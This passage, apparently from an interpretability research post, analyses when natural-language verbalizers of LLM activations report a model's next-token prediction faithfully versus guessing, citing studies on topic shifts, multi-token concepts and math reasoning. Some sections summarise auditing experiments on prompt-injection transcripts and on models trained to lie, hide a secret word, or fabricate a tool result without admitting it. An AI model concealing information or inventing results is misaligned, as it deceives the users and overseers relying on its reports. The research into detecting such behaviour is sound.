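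Easy predictions may also go through fewer changes inside the network. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to four models and recorded the layer at which the eventual prediction first took the top rank. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives reached it at around layer 20. Names also followed this pattern. When the answer to a factual question had three tokens, like "New York City", the first token reached the top rank at around layer 27 in Pythia, the second at around layer 20, and the third, which the first two had made much easier to predict, at around layer 12. An output shift contains only the net result, so it probably summarizes a prediction that settled early better than it does one that changed several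 times across the layers.

The date is the hard case, because the model is almost certain of the category and has little idea of the number. Entropy splits neatly into these two parts. If we sort the tokens into categories c, then

H(token) = H(category) + Σ_c p(c) · H(token within c)

For the invented date, the categories are "number" (98%) and "other" (2%). The category part is 0.10 and the part within categories is 3.37, so about 97% of the uncertainty is about which number comes next. This position is one of the most constrained in the table by category, but by far the least constrained by token.

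Gupta and colleagues found that models may handle the two parts at different depths. On multiple-choice questions, the permitted answers, such as the letters A to D, rose to the top ranks in the first half of the network, and the later layers then chose among them. The researchers checked this without the lens by taking an activation from a question about whether a text was positive or negative and inserting it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with one of the letters when the insertion was at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was at a late one.

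So an explanation of the date could correctly report "a number comes next" and get the number wrong. If the model doesn't assign any of the 31 numbers a much higher probability than the others, a faithful explanation gives only the category. If the model is copying a date from earlier on the page, the entropy is low for both the category and the exact number, and an explanation that says only "a date" omits part of the model's prediction. Hao reports that the NLT often identified that a date was coming but missed the exact continuation. The post doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

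### Topic shifts

Hao also found the NLT strong at clear transitions, where the model is leaving one segment of the text and beginning the next, but the post gives no example. Most paragraphs continue the topic of the one before, so a measurable definition should require both a formal break, such as a blank line or a heading, and a change of subject. A program could use a text-embedding model to convert the 100 words on each side of a break into a vector, then classify the breaks with the least similar pairs of vectors as transitions.

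An explanation at such a break could claim that a new section is beginning, or that the new section will be about kidney disease. The first claim requires almost no insight into the model, because the current token is a blank line and the claim is true at practically every blank line. The second is a substantive claim about the prediction. Hao's description fits both, so it is unclear which one the NLT tended to get right.

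The second claim can be true only if the model represents the new topic at the break. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma-2-9B in *ParaScopes*. They had the model write two paragraphs on unrelated subjects, such as blockchain and ancient Mayan architecture. They took the activations at a single position near the break, inserted them into a copy of the model with an otherwise blank prompt, and had the copy generate text. If the activations contained the next topic, the copy should write about it.

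Over 20 pairs of subjects, the average similarity between the copy's text and the second paragraph was 0.12 before the blank line, 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 after it. The new topic therefore appeared quite abruptly at the token that marks the break. The higher value after the break is less impressive, because by then the model's input includes the first words of the new paragraph.

Some of this depends on the break token itself. When the researchers put a blank line five tokens before the natural break, the copy's text had a similarity of 0.45 to the second paragraph, compared with 0.62 when it was at the natural position. But the effect varied a lot, and they conclude that a blank line can trigger the next topic in some cases but not generally.

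Pochinkov and colleagues also measured how much of the upcoming paragraph can be recovered, this time with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They inserted activations into a blank copy, and they also trained a linear map from the additions made by the last 12 layers to a vector that another program can turn into text. The map's input is fairly close to an NLT's, except that the map gets each addition separately and an NLT gets their sum, the output shift.

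| Method | At least a related subject | At least moderate detail |
|---|---|---|
| Blank prompt, no activations | 4% | not given |
| Linear map | 76% | 3% |
| Activations in a blank copy | 43% | 15% |
| First 5 tokens of the paragraph | not given | 17% |
| First 10 tokens of the paragraph | 51% | not given |
| Full preceding text | 99% | 79% |

The linear map recovered the subject more often than a model that had seen the paragraph's first ten tokens, but it almost never recovered details. In one example, the original paragraph described a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto. The map produced text about one in Cologne in 2019, and the blank copy produced a conference report with placeholders for the year, date and location.

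These experiments are a favorable case for verbalizers because the prompts largely determined what came next. One of them asked for a paragraph about cleaning a house and then one about either polycystic kidney disease or monster trucks. On a web page, by contrast, a match report may give way to a cookie notice without any earlier sign of the change. The model then has no specific topic to represent at the break, so a faithful explanation could contain no more than "a new section begins". This may also explain an apparent conflict in Hao's list, which has clear transitions among the strengths but run-together pages and unrelated headlines among the weaknesses. All of these can be called topic shifts, but only the clear transitions are likely to be marked or predictable.

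The next topic's location in the network also matters. Pochinkov and colleagues swapped layers between the two versions of the house-cleaning prompt and found that the layers about 60% to 80% of the way through had the most influence on the second paragraph's topic. NLAs usually read a layer in that range, and one named the planned rhyme at a line break in a couplet. An NLT for the whole network reads a shift, and the last layers probably contribute the most to it. If those layers mainly determine the new paragraph's first word, the paragraph's topic could be harder to find in the shift.

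### Established topics

Hao's explanation for the third condition is that a prefix which establishes one topic strongly and repeatedly may leave "a clearer, more redundant signature" in the output shift. One could measure how consistently a prefix stays on one topic by cutting its last 200 tokens into ten blocks, having a classifier name each block's topic without seeing the others, and counting how many of the ten answers agree. An article about pizza might score 10 out of 10, and a page of mixed headlines 2 or 3.

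Simple arithmetic shows why repetition could help. Suppose that w neighboring activations all contain the same topic component, of size s, together with unrelated content of typical size σ that varies independently from one position to the next. Averaging the activations leaves the topic at s and shrinks the unrelated content to σ/√w. A signal that is present at only one of the positions shrinks to s/w. The ratio of signal to unrelated content is therefore

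s√w / σ for a signal at every position, and s / (σ√w) for a signal at one position.

Averaging 16 independent activations would make the topic four times stronger relative to the noise, and a signal present in only one of them four times weaker. Neighboring activations are not fully independent, so the gain for the topic would be smaller in practice.

Bazzani and Mossing observed both effects with NLAs on Qwen3-8B. To cover long transcripts with less compute, they gave the NLA the average of many activations instead of running it on each one. In one test, the model had learned to keep a secret word, which explanations mentioned far more often at the start of the model's reply than anywhere else. Explanations mentioned the word less often as the average widened. In the other test, the model had to look something up with a broken tool and invented a result without admitting it. Explanations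 were about equally likely to mention the invention anywhere in the invented passage. Wider averages worked better until the window extended beyond the passage, and then worse. Scores on this second test differed so much between training runs that they did not use it to compare NLAs, but the rise and fall is what one would expect from the arithmetic.

This supports Hao's mechanism only by analogy, because an NLT receives the shift at one position. For repetition to help there, the model itself must do something like the averaging. Attention could do this if it were spread evenly over, say, fifty mentions of pizza, because it would then add roughly their average to the residual stream. Nobody has checked whether this happens in Hao's model. An easy test would be to average the output shifts of 16 neighboring positions and verbalize the result. Claims about the topic should stay accurate, while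 claims about the promoted token should mostly be wrong.

Some evidence that topics persist comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break an activation into many features, only a few of them active at a time. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains an SAE whose features can change quickly or slowly across the text. The slow features seem to capture broad topics, and their state separated exam questions by subject more clearly than the model's raw activations did. That comparison slightly favors the slow features because they carry over information from earlier tokens. Fast features were relatively more active at nouns, and slow features at punctuation and conjunctions. If output shifts behave the same way, the topic should be easier for a verbalizer to name at a comma than at a noun, where it might describe the noun instead. This is also consistent with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues'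 finding that NLA claims were more often true when they concerned themes or recurred at several positions.

A sudden change of topic is the hard case. If an advertisement for car insurance interrupts a long article about pizza, the model has to predict words about insurance, but the pizza topic may still be present in its activations. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports something similar for a text spliced together from a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. Most of the strongest features switched on and off sharply at the boundaries between texts, but a few stayed active in later sections unrelated to them.

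An explanation that mentions pizza in the middle of the advertisement is then difficult to grade, because it may be true of what the activation contains but is probably false of what the layers promoted. A verbalizer trained mostly on pages that stick to their topic has little basis for distinguishing the two, because on those pages the topic so far and the topic of the next few words are nearly always the same.

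### Related tokens

The fourth condition is that the promoted tokens point to the same kind of continuation. "Inch", "inches", "cm" and "feet" would meet this condition, unlike "inch", "Tuesday" and "however". A simple way to measure this is to take the ten tokens whose logits rose most, average the pairwise cosine similarity of their rows in the output matrix, and compare the result with the same average for ten random tokens.

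A group of related tokens is easy to describe with a phrase such as "units of length". Small errors in the explanation also matter less. If it names "inches" when the largest rise was for "inch", a reader still gets nearly the right idea, and the reconstructor still produces nearly the right vector.

Tokens rise together automatically to some extent, because whatever raises "inch" also tends to raise every token with a similar row. Some of these are only variants of one word, such as "inch" with and without a space before it. A high score on this measure may therefore reflect how the vocabulary is organized more than anything specific to the position.

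Hao includes this condition because related tokens make it easier to generate "a plausible explanation". This is a weaker claim than that the explanation is more likely to be right, and in Hao's own audit, plausible explanations were no more accurate about the tokens than implausible ones. The difference between plausibility and accuracy matters most when tokens are closely related but have opposite implications. "Increased" and "decreased" appear in similar contexts and probably have fairly similar rows. In the sentiment task that Gupta and colleagues studied, "positive" and "negative" both reached the top ranks by the middle of the network, and the model on average ranked "positive" higher until the last layer, whatever the eventual answer. An explanation that the model "prepared to give a sentiment label" would be correct in every case but wouldn't distinguish "positive" from "negative",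 which is what a reader wants to know.

The four conditions also overlap a great deal. The pizza list has few continuations, one dominant topic and a set of related tokens, so we can't tell which of these three conditions made a good explanation of it good.

### Easy to read or easy to guess

The NLT may have done well in these places simply because common words and dominant topics are easy to guess. A verbalizer could guess them correctly while getting very little information from the output shift.

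A guesser that knows the text but has no access to the model does best by always naming the most likely next word. If its sense of what is likely roughly matches the model's, it will agree with the model's top choice most often where one word dominates. After "the ranks", nearly any competent guesser will name "of", but after "March", it has about a 3% chance of naming any particular number. The guesser's results would therefore improve as the text becomes more constrained, which is the pattern Hao describes for the NLT. We would expect this pattern whether the verbalizer reads the model's prediction well or only guesses well, so we can't use it to determine which is the case.

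The NLT's verbalizer does not receive the text, so it can't guess in exactly this way, but it needs only a little information to make a good guess. If it can detect from the shift that the last word was a plural noun, "of" is a good guess. If it can detect that the text is about pizza and that a number has just appeared, "inch" is a good guess. If it can't detect anything, it can still name a common word.

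Guessing common words often works. Gupta and colleagues sorted the vocabulary by how often each token appears in Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens made up about a quarter of the text but about a third of Pythia's final predictions. At the first layer, the tuned lens showed one of these ten as the top guess in more than 75% of cases, and later layers replaced about 80% of those guesses. The researchers suggest that a model with hardly any context does best by relying on word frequencies. A verbalizer with a hard-to-read vector is in much the same position, so it may also do best by guessing common words.

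For comparison, the predictions from Hao's rebuilt shifts agreed with the model's own top token in 29.5% of cases. If the ten most common tokens account for a similar share of Qwen's predictions, a method could reach that score by getting those ten right every time and everything else wrong. This doesn't show that the NLT works this way, and choosing correctly among the ten still takes some information. But the figure is compatible with a method that fails on every unusual word, and the "of" in Hao's first example is almost certainly one of the ten most common tokens.

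The objection also applies to established topics. After 200 tokens about pizza, "the text is about pizza" is true at nearly every position. A verbalizer that picks up the topic once can keep repeating it and almost always be right, without describing what the model did at any particular token.

### Evidence from 4.7 million explanations

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide the largest study of how explanations vary with position. They ran the released NLAs for four open models on every token of thousands of transcripts, which produced 4,705,657 explanations. Two of the four transcript datasets contain prompt injections, which are text in the input meant to give the model new instructions. In the other two, the model lies or conceals a secret word. A judge model read each explanation on its own and decided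 whether it was about the threat in that dataset. The labels therefore measure whether an explanation is relevant, not whether it is true.

The share of relevant explanations was between about 1% and 30% on three datasets, depending on the model. On the fourth, Tensor Trust, it was 68–86%, so an auditor who picked a position at random would usually get a relevant explanation. The share was high mainly because the prompts in Tensor Trust have a dominant topic, guarding an access code, and had little to do with the attacks. The judge also accepted explanations of a model that was obeying the instruction to guard the code. Relevant explanations were less common in the transcripts where the attack succeeded.

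Torrielli and colleagues made a better comparison using a dataset in which the injected instruction sits inside an ordinary user message. They compared positions inside the injected text with positions elsewhere in the same message, so the format and the speaker's role stayed the same. Explanations were relevant 13 to 66 times more often inside the injected text. This is much stronger evidence than a high overall rate, because an NLA that mentioned injections indiscriminately would have had the same rate in both places.

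The study also tested whether the entropy of the next-token prediction shows where relevant explanations are, and found a weak relationship whose direction depended on the dataset. With instructions injected into user data, relevant explanations tended to come from positions where the model was more certain. On the other three datasets, they tended to come from positions where it was less certain. Torrielli and colleagues point out that an injected instruction is fluent, predictable text, while a model that withholds a word is uncertain where the word would go. Low entropy is therefore not a general sign of a useful explanation. This doesn't contradict Hao, who examined whether explanations of the prediction were right, but an auditor who reads only the constrained positions could miss the most interesting ones.

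In total, the researchers tried 13 measurements of the model's predictions, attention and activations. A simple ranking based on where a token sits in the conversation, such as in the user's message or in the formatting before the reply, did better than the best single measurement in 12 of 14 combinations of dataset and model. With this ranking, reading 5% of the positions was nearly as good as reading all of them on three datasets, in the sense of finding at least one relevant explanation:

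| Dataset | 5% chosen by place in the conversation | 5% chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions in user data | 99.5% | 76.1% |
| Tensor Trust | 100% | 100% |
| Secret words | 95.8% | 59.4% |

Each figure is a percentage of the success rate achieved by reading every position. On the dataset of lies, the ranking reached only 81.3% because the evidence is spread over the whole conversation. Base rates again affect the Tensor Trust row, where a perfect score was possible without any method.

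Explanations did fairly well at transitions. Torrielli and colleagues combined pairs of measurements into a score that predicts where relevant explanations will be. On three of the four datasets, this score was generally higher for the formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply than for the message itself. Similarly, Bazzani and Mossing observed that the secret word came up most at the start of the reply. Both results make it more plausible that explanations at section breaks are informative. But at the start of a reply, the model has just received a complete request and must choose a response, which is rarely true at a blank line in a web page.

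### A test that would separate reading from guessing

Distinguishing the two accounts requires positions where they predict different results. For constrained continuations, these are the positions where the model assigns nearly all its probability to an unusual word. Repetitive text contains many of them, such as the second "when people say plasma" in the earlier GPT-2 example, where no one would guess "plasma" from word frequencies.

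| | Common next word | Rare next word |
|---|---|---|
| Model certain | "of" after "the ranks" | "plasma" in a repeated phrase |
| Model uncertain | "and" or a comma after a finished clause | a first name after "her sister" |

If the NLT does well because a high-confidence prediction shows up clearly in the output shift, it should do well across the top row. If it does well because common words are easy to guess, it should do well down the left-hand column and badly on "plasma". Hao's examples with "of" and "inch" don't help much in deciding between these explanations, because both words are easy to guess in context.

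The test should also include an explicit guesser, scored by the same rules. The explanations borrowed from other positions, suggested earlier as a chance baseline, could play this part if they came from places with the same current word and a similar topic. In each group of positions, the useful figure is then the share of the guesser's errors that the NLT avoids:

gain = (NLT accuracy − guesser accuracy) / (1 − guesser accuracy)

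Suppose the NLT is right at 90% of constrained positions and the guesser at 88%. The gain is 0.02/0.12, or about 17%. If the NLT is right at 40% of open positions and the guesser at 20%, the gain there is 0.20/0.80, or 25%. The NLT would be right far more often at constrained positions, but its gain over the guesser would be larger at open ones.

The house-cleaning prompt suggests a good test for topic shifts. Two versions of the prompt can have identical first paragraphs and differ only in whether the instruction at the top gives the next topic as kidney disease or monster trucks. An explanation at the blank line would have to name the right topic. "A new section begins" would score zero, and guessing between the two topics from the first paragraph alone would be right half the time. For established topics, one could insert an unrelated sentence into a long article about pizza and count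 how many tokens pass before the explanations reflect the change. A verbalizer that repeats the dominant topic would still mention pizza, while one that reads the model's prediction should switch as soon as the prediction does.

The conditions overlap, so the analysis should vary one at a time, for instance by comparing equally certain predictions with and without an established topic. Hao's 5,000 held-out shifts would probably be enough for the common combinations. Ordinary web text may contain too few positions where the model is certain of a rare word, so it would be safer to collect those deliberately.

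## Where explanations go wrong: exact tokens, names and numbers

Hao lists five kinds of case where the NLT struggled. In some, the model is about to write something exact, such as a date, a particular name or the rest of a half-written word. Others involve messy web pages, tokens that are likely but were not promoted, and different texts that produce similar output shifts. Hao gives no counts, so it is unclear which failure is most common. The causes and remedies also differ. A verbalizer may miss information in the shift, or the information may not be there at all.

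### Word fragments, dates and numbers

An output shift mostly concerns the next token, which may be only a small part of what the model goes on to write. Some tokenizers, for example, split numbers into single digits. If a model with such a tokenizer is about to write "17" after "March", the next token is "1", as it would be for 12 or 19. The model doesn't have to determine the 7 until the following position. An explanation that the model "prepared to write 17" may therefore include a digit the model hasn't determined yet, while "prepared to write a date" is true but leaves out the "1". This may be one reason why the NLT often missed the exact continuation of a date.

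Word fragments are harder still because they often mean nothing by themselves. In the earlier GPT-2 example, the right continuation of "aut" was "oregressive". A verbalizer that detected this token could infer "autoregressive", but "ing" or "er" would fit thousands of words. To name the whole word in those cases, the verbalizer would also need the preceding fragment, and it doesn't receive the text.

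*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* quotes an NLA explanation that gets a singer's real name wrong. The source text gives the name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B offers Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Each of these surnames contains "ell", the last three letters of Grizzell, so the verbalizer seems to have recovered that fragment and made up the rest.

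### Concepts that span several tokens

The same difficulty affects whole phrases. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) give Llama-3.1-8B a prompt that asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the model should first work out that the object is a black hole. At layer 24, the Jacobian lens ranks "black" eighth. It can't rank "black hole" because the phrase is not in the vocabulary, and "black" alone could just as well refer to black coffee. Adding the vectors for "black" and "hole" doesn't solve the problem, because "hole black" has the same sum.

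To find where the information gets lost, the researchers took 500 words that are single tokens in all five models they studied, so the lens already had a reference vector for each. They then made the models read each word as two fragments, such as "air" and "port", and tried to identify the original word's vector among the 500.

| Vector used to find the word | Correct word ranked first |
|---|---|
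| First fragment | 29–58% |
| Average of the two fragments | 23–67% |
| The model's own activations after reading both | 98–99.8% |

The models had combined the fragments almost perfectly. What failed was the attempt to represent the word by its separate tokens.

Gong and colleagues build on this with a method called Concept Lens, which takes promising first tokens from an existing lens and has the model complete them, using the original text as context. It then runs the model on each candidate phrase in a fixed, unrelated passage and compares the resulting activations with the one under study. In 2,400 prompts like the one about black holes, the right concept reached the top ten in 36.6% of cases with the Jacobian lens and 54.5% with a variant called the R-lens. With a method limited to a fixed list of 38,400 concepts, the figure was 21.7%. When the researchers added the right concept to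 the candidates, it reached the top ten in 80–99% of cases, so the main difficulty was generating the right candidate.

Replacing one concept's vector with another's inside the model brought the answer for the new concept into the top ten in 28–61% of trials, compared with 2–5% for random vectors. The vectors therefore affect the model's answers as well as labeling the activation. But Gong and colleagues warn that a model may sometimes answer without ever representing the concept that a prompt seems to require.

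Hao's verbalizer has less information than the models in this study, which completed the concept 89.9% of the time when given the correct first token and the source text. An NLT's verbalizer has no source text, so even if it detects "black", it must find the rest in the shift or guess. The teacher's lens readings don't supply the rest, because they too list single tokens. This problem affects ordinary words as well as phrases. More than a third of the concepts in the study were single written words, such as "blackmail", that the tokenizers split.

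### The right domain and the wrong name

Hao reports that the NLT frequently recognized the general domain but named the wrong entity or subdomain. Explanations with these errors may still get high reconstruction scores. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the variance in output shifts lies between domains, such as sport and medicine, and 20% lies within them. An explanation that gives only the domain could then reach an FVE of 0.8 without naming any entity correctly. Hao's FVE of 0.503 could similarly come mostly from coarse information.

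This doesn't explain why the verbalizer names anyone at all. The reward offers a reason. Suppose the next item is one of 31 equally likely names, and each adds its own component to the shift, at right angles to the others and with a squared length of 1. Suppose also that the verbalizer can identify the right name 30% of the time. A well-trained reconstructor learns to trust the name only partly, so it adds 0.3 of that name's component and a little of every other. The errors in this part of the shift are then:

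| Explanation | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Gives only the category | 0.97 |
| Gives the right name | 0.51 |
| Gives a wrong name | 1.06 |
| Always gives a name, right 30% of the time | 0.89 on average |

Always giving a name earns more reward than giving only the category, even though 70% of the names are false. In this example, naming increases the reward whenever the verbalizer does better than chance, which is 1 in 31. Unlike the reconstructor, the reader has no way to know that the name is only 30% likely to be correct.

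### Messy pages and tokens that were already likely

Messy web text, such as forum metadata or lists of unrelated headlines, produced explanations that Hao calls unstable. Hao suggests there may be no single coherent computation to summarize in such text. Attention can bring in material from several parts of a page, and the layers add it all to the same vector. If three topics contribute about equally, a small change in the vector could decide which one the verbalizer describes. On a page about pizza, one topic would dominate, and the same small change would not affect which topic the verbalizer describes.

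But the model can make a confident prediction even on a messy page. After a username in a forum header, it may be nearly certain that a date or a line break comes next, and "continues the header" would be a complete explanation. If the NLT fails there too, the training examples are a more likely cause, because the teacher had to explain which ambiguity the model resolved on a page that made little sense. Comparing low-entropy and high-entropy positions on messy pages would help separate these causes.

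Another failure Hao lists is that the NLT describes tokens as promoted when they rank high in the final prediction, even though their logits fell. If this happens because the shift contains little information about the starting logits, giving the verbalizer the current token would supply that information, because the early vector depends only on that token.

### Two contexts with nearly the same shift

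The last failure Hao describes is a lack of identifiability, where the shift doesn't contain enough information to determine what the explanation is supposed to report. Different contexts can produce similar shifts, and the NLT may then recover only that the model will "prepare for a noun".

For example, one text might end "the vet examined the" and another "the mechanic examined the". To keep the arithmetic simple, we use a shift with only two numbers and ignore normalization and the small early vector. The first number is large whenever a noun comes next, and the second separates animals from machines. The output matrix has the row (1, 3) for "dog" and (1, −3) for "engine".

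| | Vector | Logit for "dog" | Logit for "engine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift after the vet text | (10, 1) | 13 | 7 |
| Shift after the mechanic text | (10, −1) | 7 | 13 |
| Reconstruction from "prepare for a noun" | (10, 0) | 10 | 10 |

The two shifts have a cosine of 0.98, but the model's odds are about 400 to 1 for "dog" over "engine" in one text and the reverse in the other. The reconstruction has a cosine of 0.995 with both shifts and misses 1% of their squared length, yet it makes "dog" and "engine" equally likely. The shift identifies the noun in this case, but the two shifts differ so little that a verbalizer can leave out the difference and still score very well.

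Now take "she picked up the" from a novel and "visitors admired the" from a guidebook, and suppose the model expects a noun in both but has no preference among nouns. Both shifts are (10, 0). No verbalizer can tell which text it came from, because its input is the same. If it mentions a novel, it is guessing. In general, if C is the context and Z the explanation, and the verbalizer receives only Δ, then

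I(C; Z) ≤ I(C; Δ)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. This is the data-processing inequality, and it holds for a verbalizer of any size. Real shifts have 896 numbers and will rarely match exactly, so in practice the question is whether the difference between two contexts is large enough to detect among everything else that varies.

Hao describes the NLT as unable to identify "which noun, number, entity, or event is intended", but some of these are harder to identify than others. Both texts in each pair end in "the", so they have the same early vector h₀. If their shifts were also the same, their final vectors would be too, and the model would make identical predictions. So if the model strongly favors "dog" and the NLT's explanation is only "a noun", the shift must contain the preference, and the verbalizer or its training is at fault. The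 event that the text describes may be impossible to identify from the shift, because two events can lead to the same prediction and the shift may contain nothing that distinguishes them.

Even when the verbalizer detects a distinction and writes it down, the reward may not reflect it. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* gives an example with four equally likely vectors of length 1, which point right, left, up and down. The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of them. But the remaining two average to zero, so the reconstructor has no better guess than before. With predictions also restricted to length 1, the lowest possible average error is

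2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the vectors that fit the explanation. This is 2 both with "horizontal" and with no explanation. The paper's alternative reward, in which the reconstructor removes noise from a copy of the vector, does credit "horizontal". The gain is about ln 2, which is the information gained by halving the number of candidates.

A difference between vectors can still identify an exact word. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* compared the activations of models trained to conceal a secret word with those of the original model. Verbalizing the differences recovered the word for most of the trained models. This case is easier than Hao's because the training had centered on one word, whereas the shift across a whole network includes everything the layers added.

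### What a larger verbalizer could change

Hao suggests that the planned 7B verbalizer may do better on the harder continuations. The best evidence for this comes from *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), in which Qwen models of four sizes answered questions about activations from the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The overlap between their answers and the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.25 with a 0.6B verbalizer to 0.28 with 4B, 0.29 with 8B and 0.31 with 14B.

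These gains are modest, and part of them could come from better guessing. A separate comparison removed the activation and kept only the verbalizer's question-answering training. The verbalizer still did much better than an untrained model on classification questions, but it was weak at retrieving facts and summarizing the text. Even the full method had trouble recovering fine details from a single activation.

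A larger verbalizer has learned more names and more ways to complete a word fragment. It may also be better at detecting small differences, such as the one between "dog" and "engine". It should help most with fragments and with wrong names, provided the shift contains the right ones. It can't recover the difference between the novel and the guidebook, and might write a more convincing guess instead.

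If Hao kept studying the 0.5B model, the larger verbalizer would also have to read vectors from a model with a different internal format. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* handles this with a trained adapter, and its verbalizers did about as well with another model's activations as with their own.

### Competition problems answered without written reasoning

Mathematics problems make it easy to check whether an explanation has the right numbers. Language models usually solve them by writing out their steps, called a chain of thought. In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) made three models answer immediately, without writing out steps, so that any reasoning had to happen inside the network. They then tested whether NLAs could describe that reasoning.

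They used the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B on about 900 problems, two-thirds from US middle-school contests and the rest from Hungarian high-school contests. Each prompt included ten solved examples and stated the problem five times, which improved the models' answers slightly. The NLA then described the activation at the last position before the answer, taken from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. Five instances of Claude Opus 4.7 graded each explanation, and the researchers took the median grade. The graders agreed almost perfectly on whether an explanation gave the model's output, but much less on whether it revealed a mistake.

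Most of the problems were too hard for the models, so Hu and Greenblatt concentrated on the 123 easiest. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated that a typical participant in the AIME, a US contest for strong high-school students, would solve each of these within a minute. Gemma and Llama each got 45 right. Qwen's NLA did much worse than the other two.

| What the explanation contained | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
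|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The output, singled out from other candidates | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| At least a hint of reasoning that could lead to the output | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
| Something like a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |
| At least a hint of a mistake that could explain the output | – | 6% | – | 3% |

The percentages for right answers are imprecise because there were only 45 right answers per model. The 42%, for instance, has a 95% interval of 28% to 58%. Even so, the explanations mentioned the output much more often than they singled it out. They often listed several numbers, and a reader who didn't already know the output couldn't have told which one the model would output.

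In the 123 problems, no hint about a mistake made the graders reasonably confident that the mistake explained the wrong answer. Among Gemma's 763 wrong answers in the full set, the explanations for two did. In one of these problems, the task was to find the smallest n such that 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561. The NLA's explanation mentions Carmichael numbers and the smallest pseudoprime, a composite number that passes certain tests for primes, and 561 is the smallest Carmichael number. The explanation seems to identify the real mistake, but Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake without it.

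Explanations also identified the kind of problem but got its numbers or other details wrong. For a question about how many 24-cent cans of soup one can buy for a dollar, Gemma's NLA described dividing a dollar by 25 cents. An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B, tested in the same study, described a bucket losing 2 gallons of water every 10 minutes as being filled at 2 liters every 10 minutes.

Hu and Greenblatt tested whether the NLAs could capture such details at all by comparing the NLAs' reconstructions with a constant vector, the average direction of the activations. Across different problems, the constant was closer to Qwen's activations than its NLA's reconstructions were. When only the price of the soup varied, the constant was closer than the reconstructions for all three models. The reconstructions for Gemma still clearly reflected the change in price, those for Llama reflected it weakly,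 and those for Qwen seemed not to reflect it.

This can happen even when the reconstruction score on ordinary text is high. Suppose an NLA has an FVE of 0.75, so its error is 25% of the variance across all kinds of text. If activations on mathematics problems vary only a fifth as much and the error stays the same, the FVE on those problems is 1 − 0.25/0.20 = −0.25, which is worse than the constant. For Qwen, though, much of the error was a bias in one direction. After a follow-up in the comments on the post corrected for this bias, more than three-quarters of the reconstructions did better than the constant.

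Hu and Greenblatt caution that the model may not have computed its answer by the layer the NLA reads. They trained simple classifiers to predict the first token of Gemma's answer from its activations. At the last layer, these were right about 80% of the time, but at the NLA's layer they did no better than always predicting "1", which was right 35% of the time. This evidence is tentative because the classifiers had little training data, but it suggests that failing to name the output shouldn't automatically count against an NLA. This reasoning doesn't apply to an NLT for the whole network, because its shift extends to the last layer, where the model has computed at least the first token of its answer. For an answer like 561, that may be only the "5".

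The hints of reasoning may not come from the model's reasoning either. Hu and Greenblatt had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write imitation explanations from the problem statements alone. A single imitation usually led to a worse reconstruction of the activations than the NLA's explanation did, but the best of ten could match it. The NLA could therefore have recovered the problem, guessed the output and made up the steps in between. That would also fit the higher rate of apparent reasoning before right answers, because steps to a right answer are easier to invent than steps to a wrong one.

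## Telling a report on the model from a guess about the text

Suppose an NLT receives the shift at "the ranks" and correctly writes that "of" comes next. It could have produced this answer in three ways. It may have detected in the shift that the model favors "of". It may have detected only that the text ends in "the ranks" and completed the phrase itself. Or it may have detected almost nothing and guessed "of" because that word often follows a noun. Only the first is a report on the model's prediction, but all three produce the same sentence and get the same accuracy score.

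The difference between a report and a guess matters most when a model does something unexpected, because that is when people most want an explanation. A verbalizer that guesses from the text alone will be right about a model that behaves normally but wrong about one with a strange belief or an unusual habit.

Li and colleagues call information privileged if one can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They tested whether two question-answering verbalizers convey any such information.

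### Answering without the activations

The researchers first used a test from earlier work on verbalizers. The target, which is the model under study, reads a prompt that mentions a subject, such as the United States. The verbalizer then has to name something related to it, such as the currency. The questions fell into six categories, including athletes' sports and the companies behind products. For comparison, they gave the prompt and the question to an ordinary copy of the same language model, without any activations.

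| Method | What it receives | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA verbalizer | Activations at every token | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | One activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary model | The text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The figures are average accuracies over the six categories. The ordinary model did at least as well as both verbalizers, even though the scoring favored the verbalizers. An answer counted only if it appeared within 20 tokens, and the ordinary model tends to write longer answers. Patchscopes also got one try for each layer of the verbalizer and passed if any try was right. Accuracy also varied by category. With Llama, the LatentQA verbalizer was better at naming an athlete's sport (0.84 against 0.76) and worse at matching foods with countries (0.45 against 0.58).

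The verbalizers may still have found "dollar" in the activations, but a test that a model can pass from the text alone can't show whether they did.

### Recovering the text first

A verbalizer doesn't receive the text, so it would first have to recover the text from the activations before it could use it to answer. To test whether this is possible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to rebuild a passage from its activations at layer 15 of Llama. They then gave the rebuilt text, including any errors, to an ordinary Llama and asked it the same questions they had asked the verbalizer.

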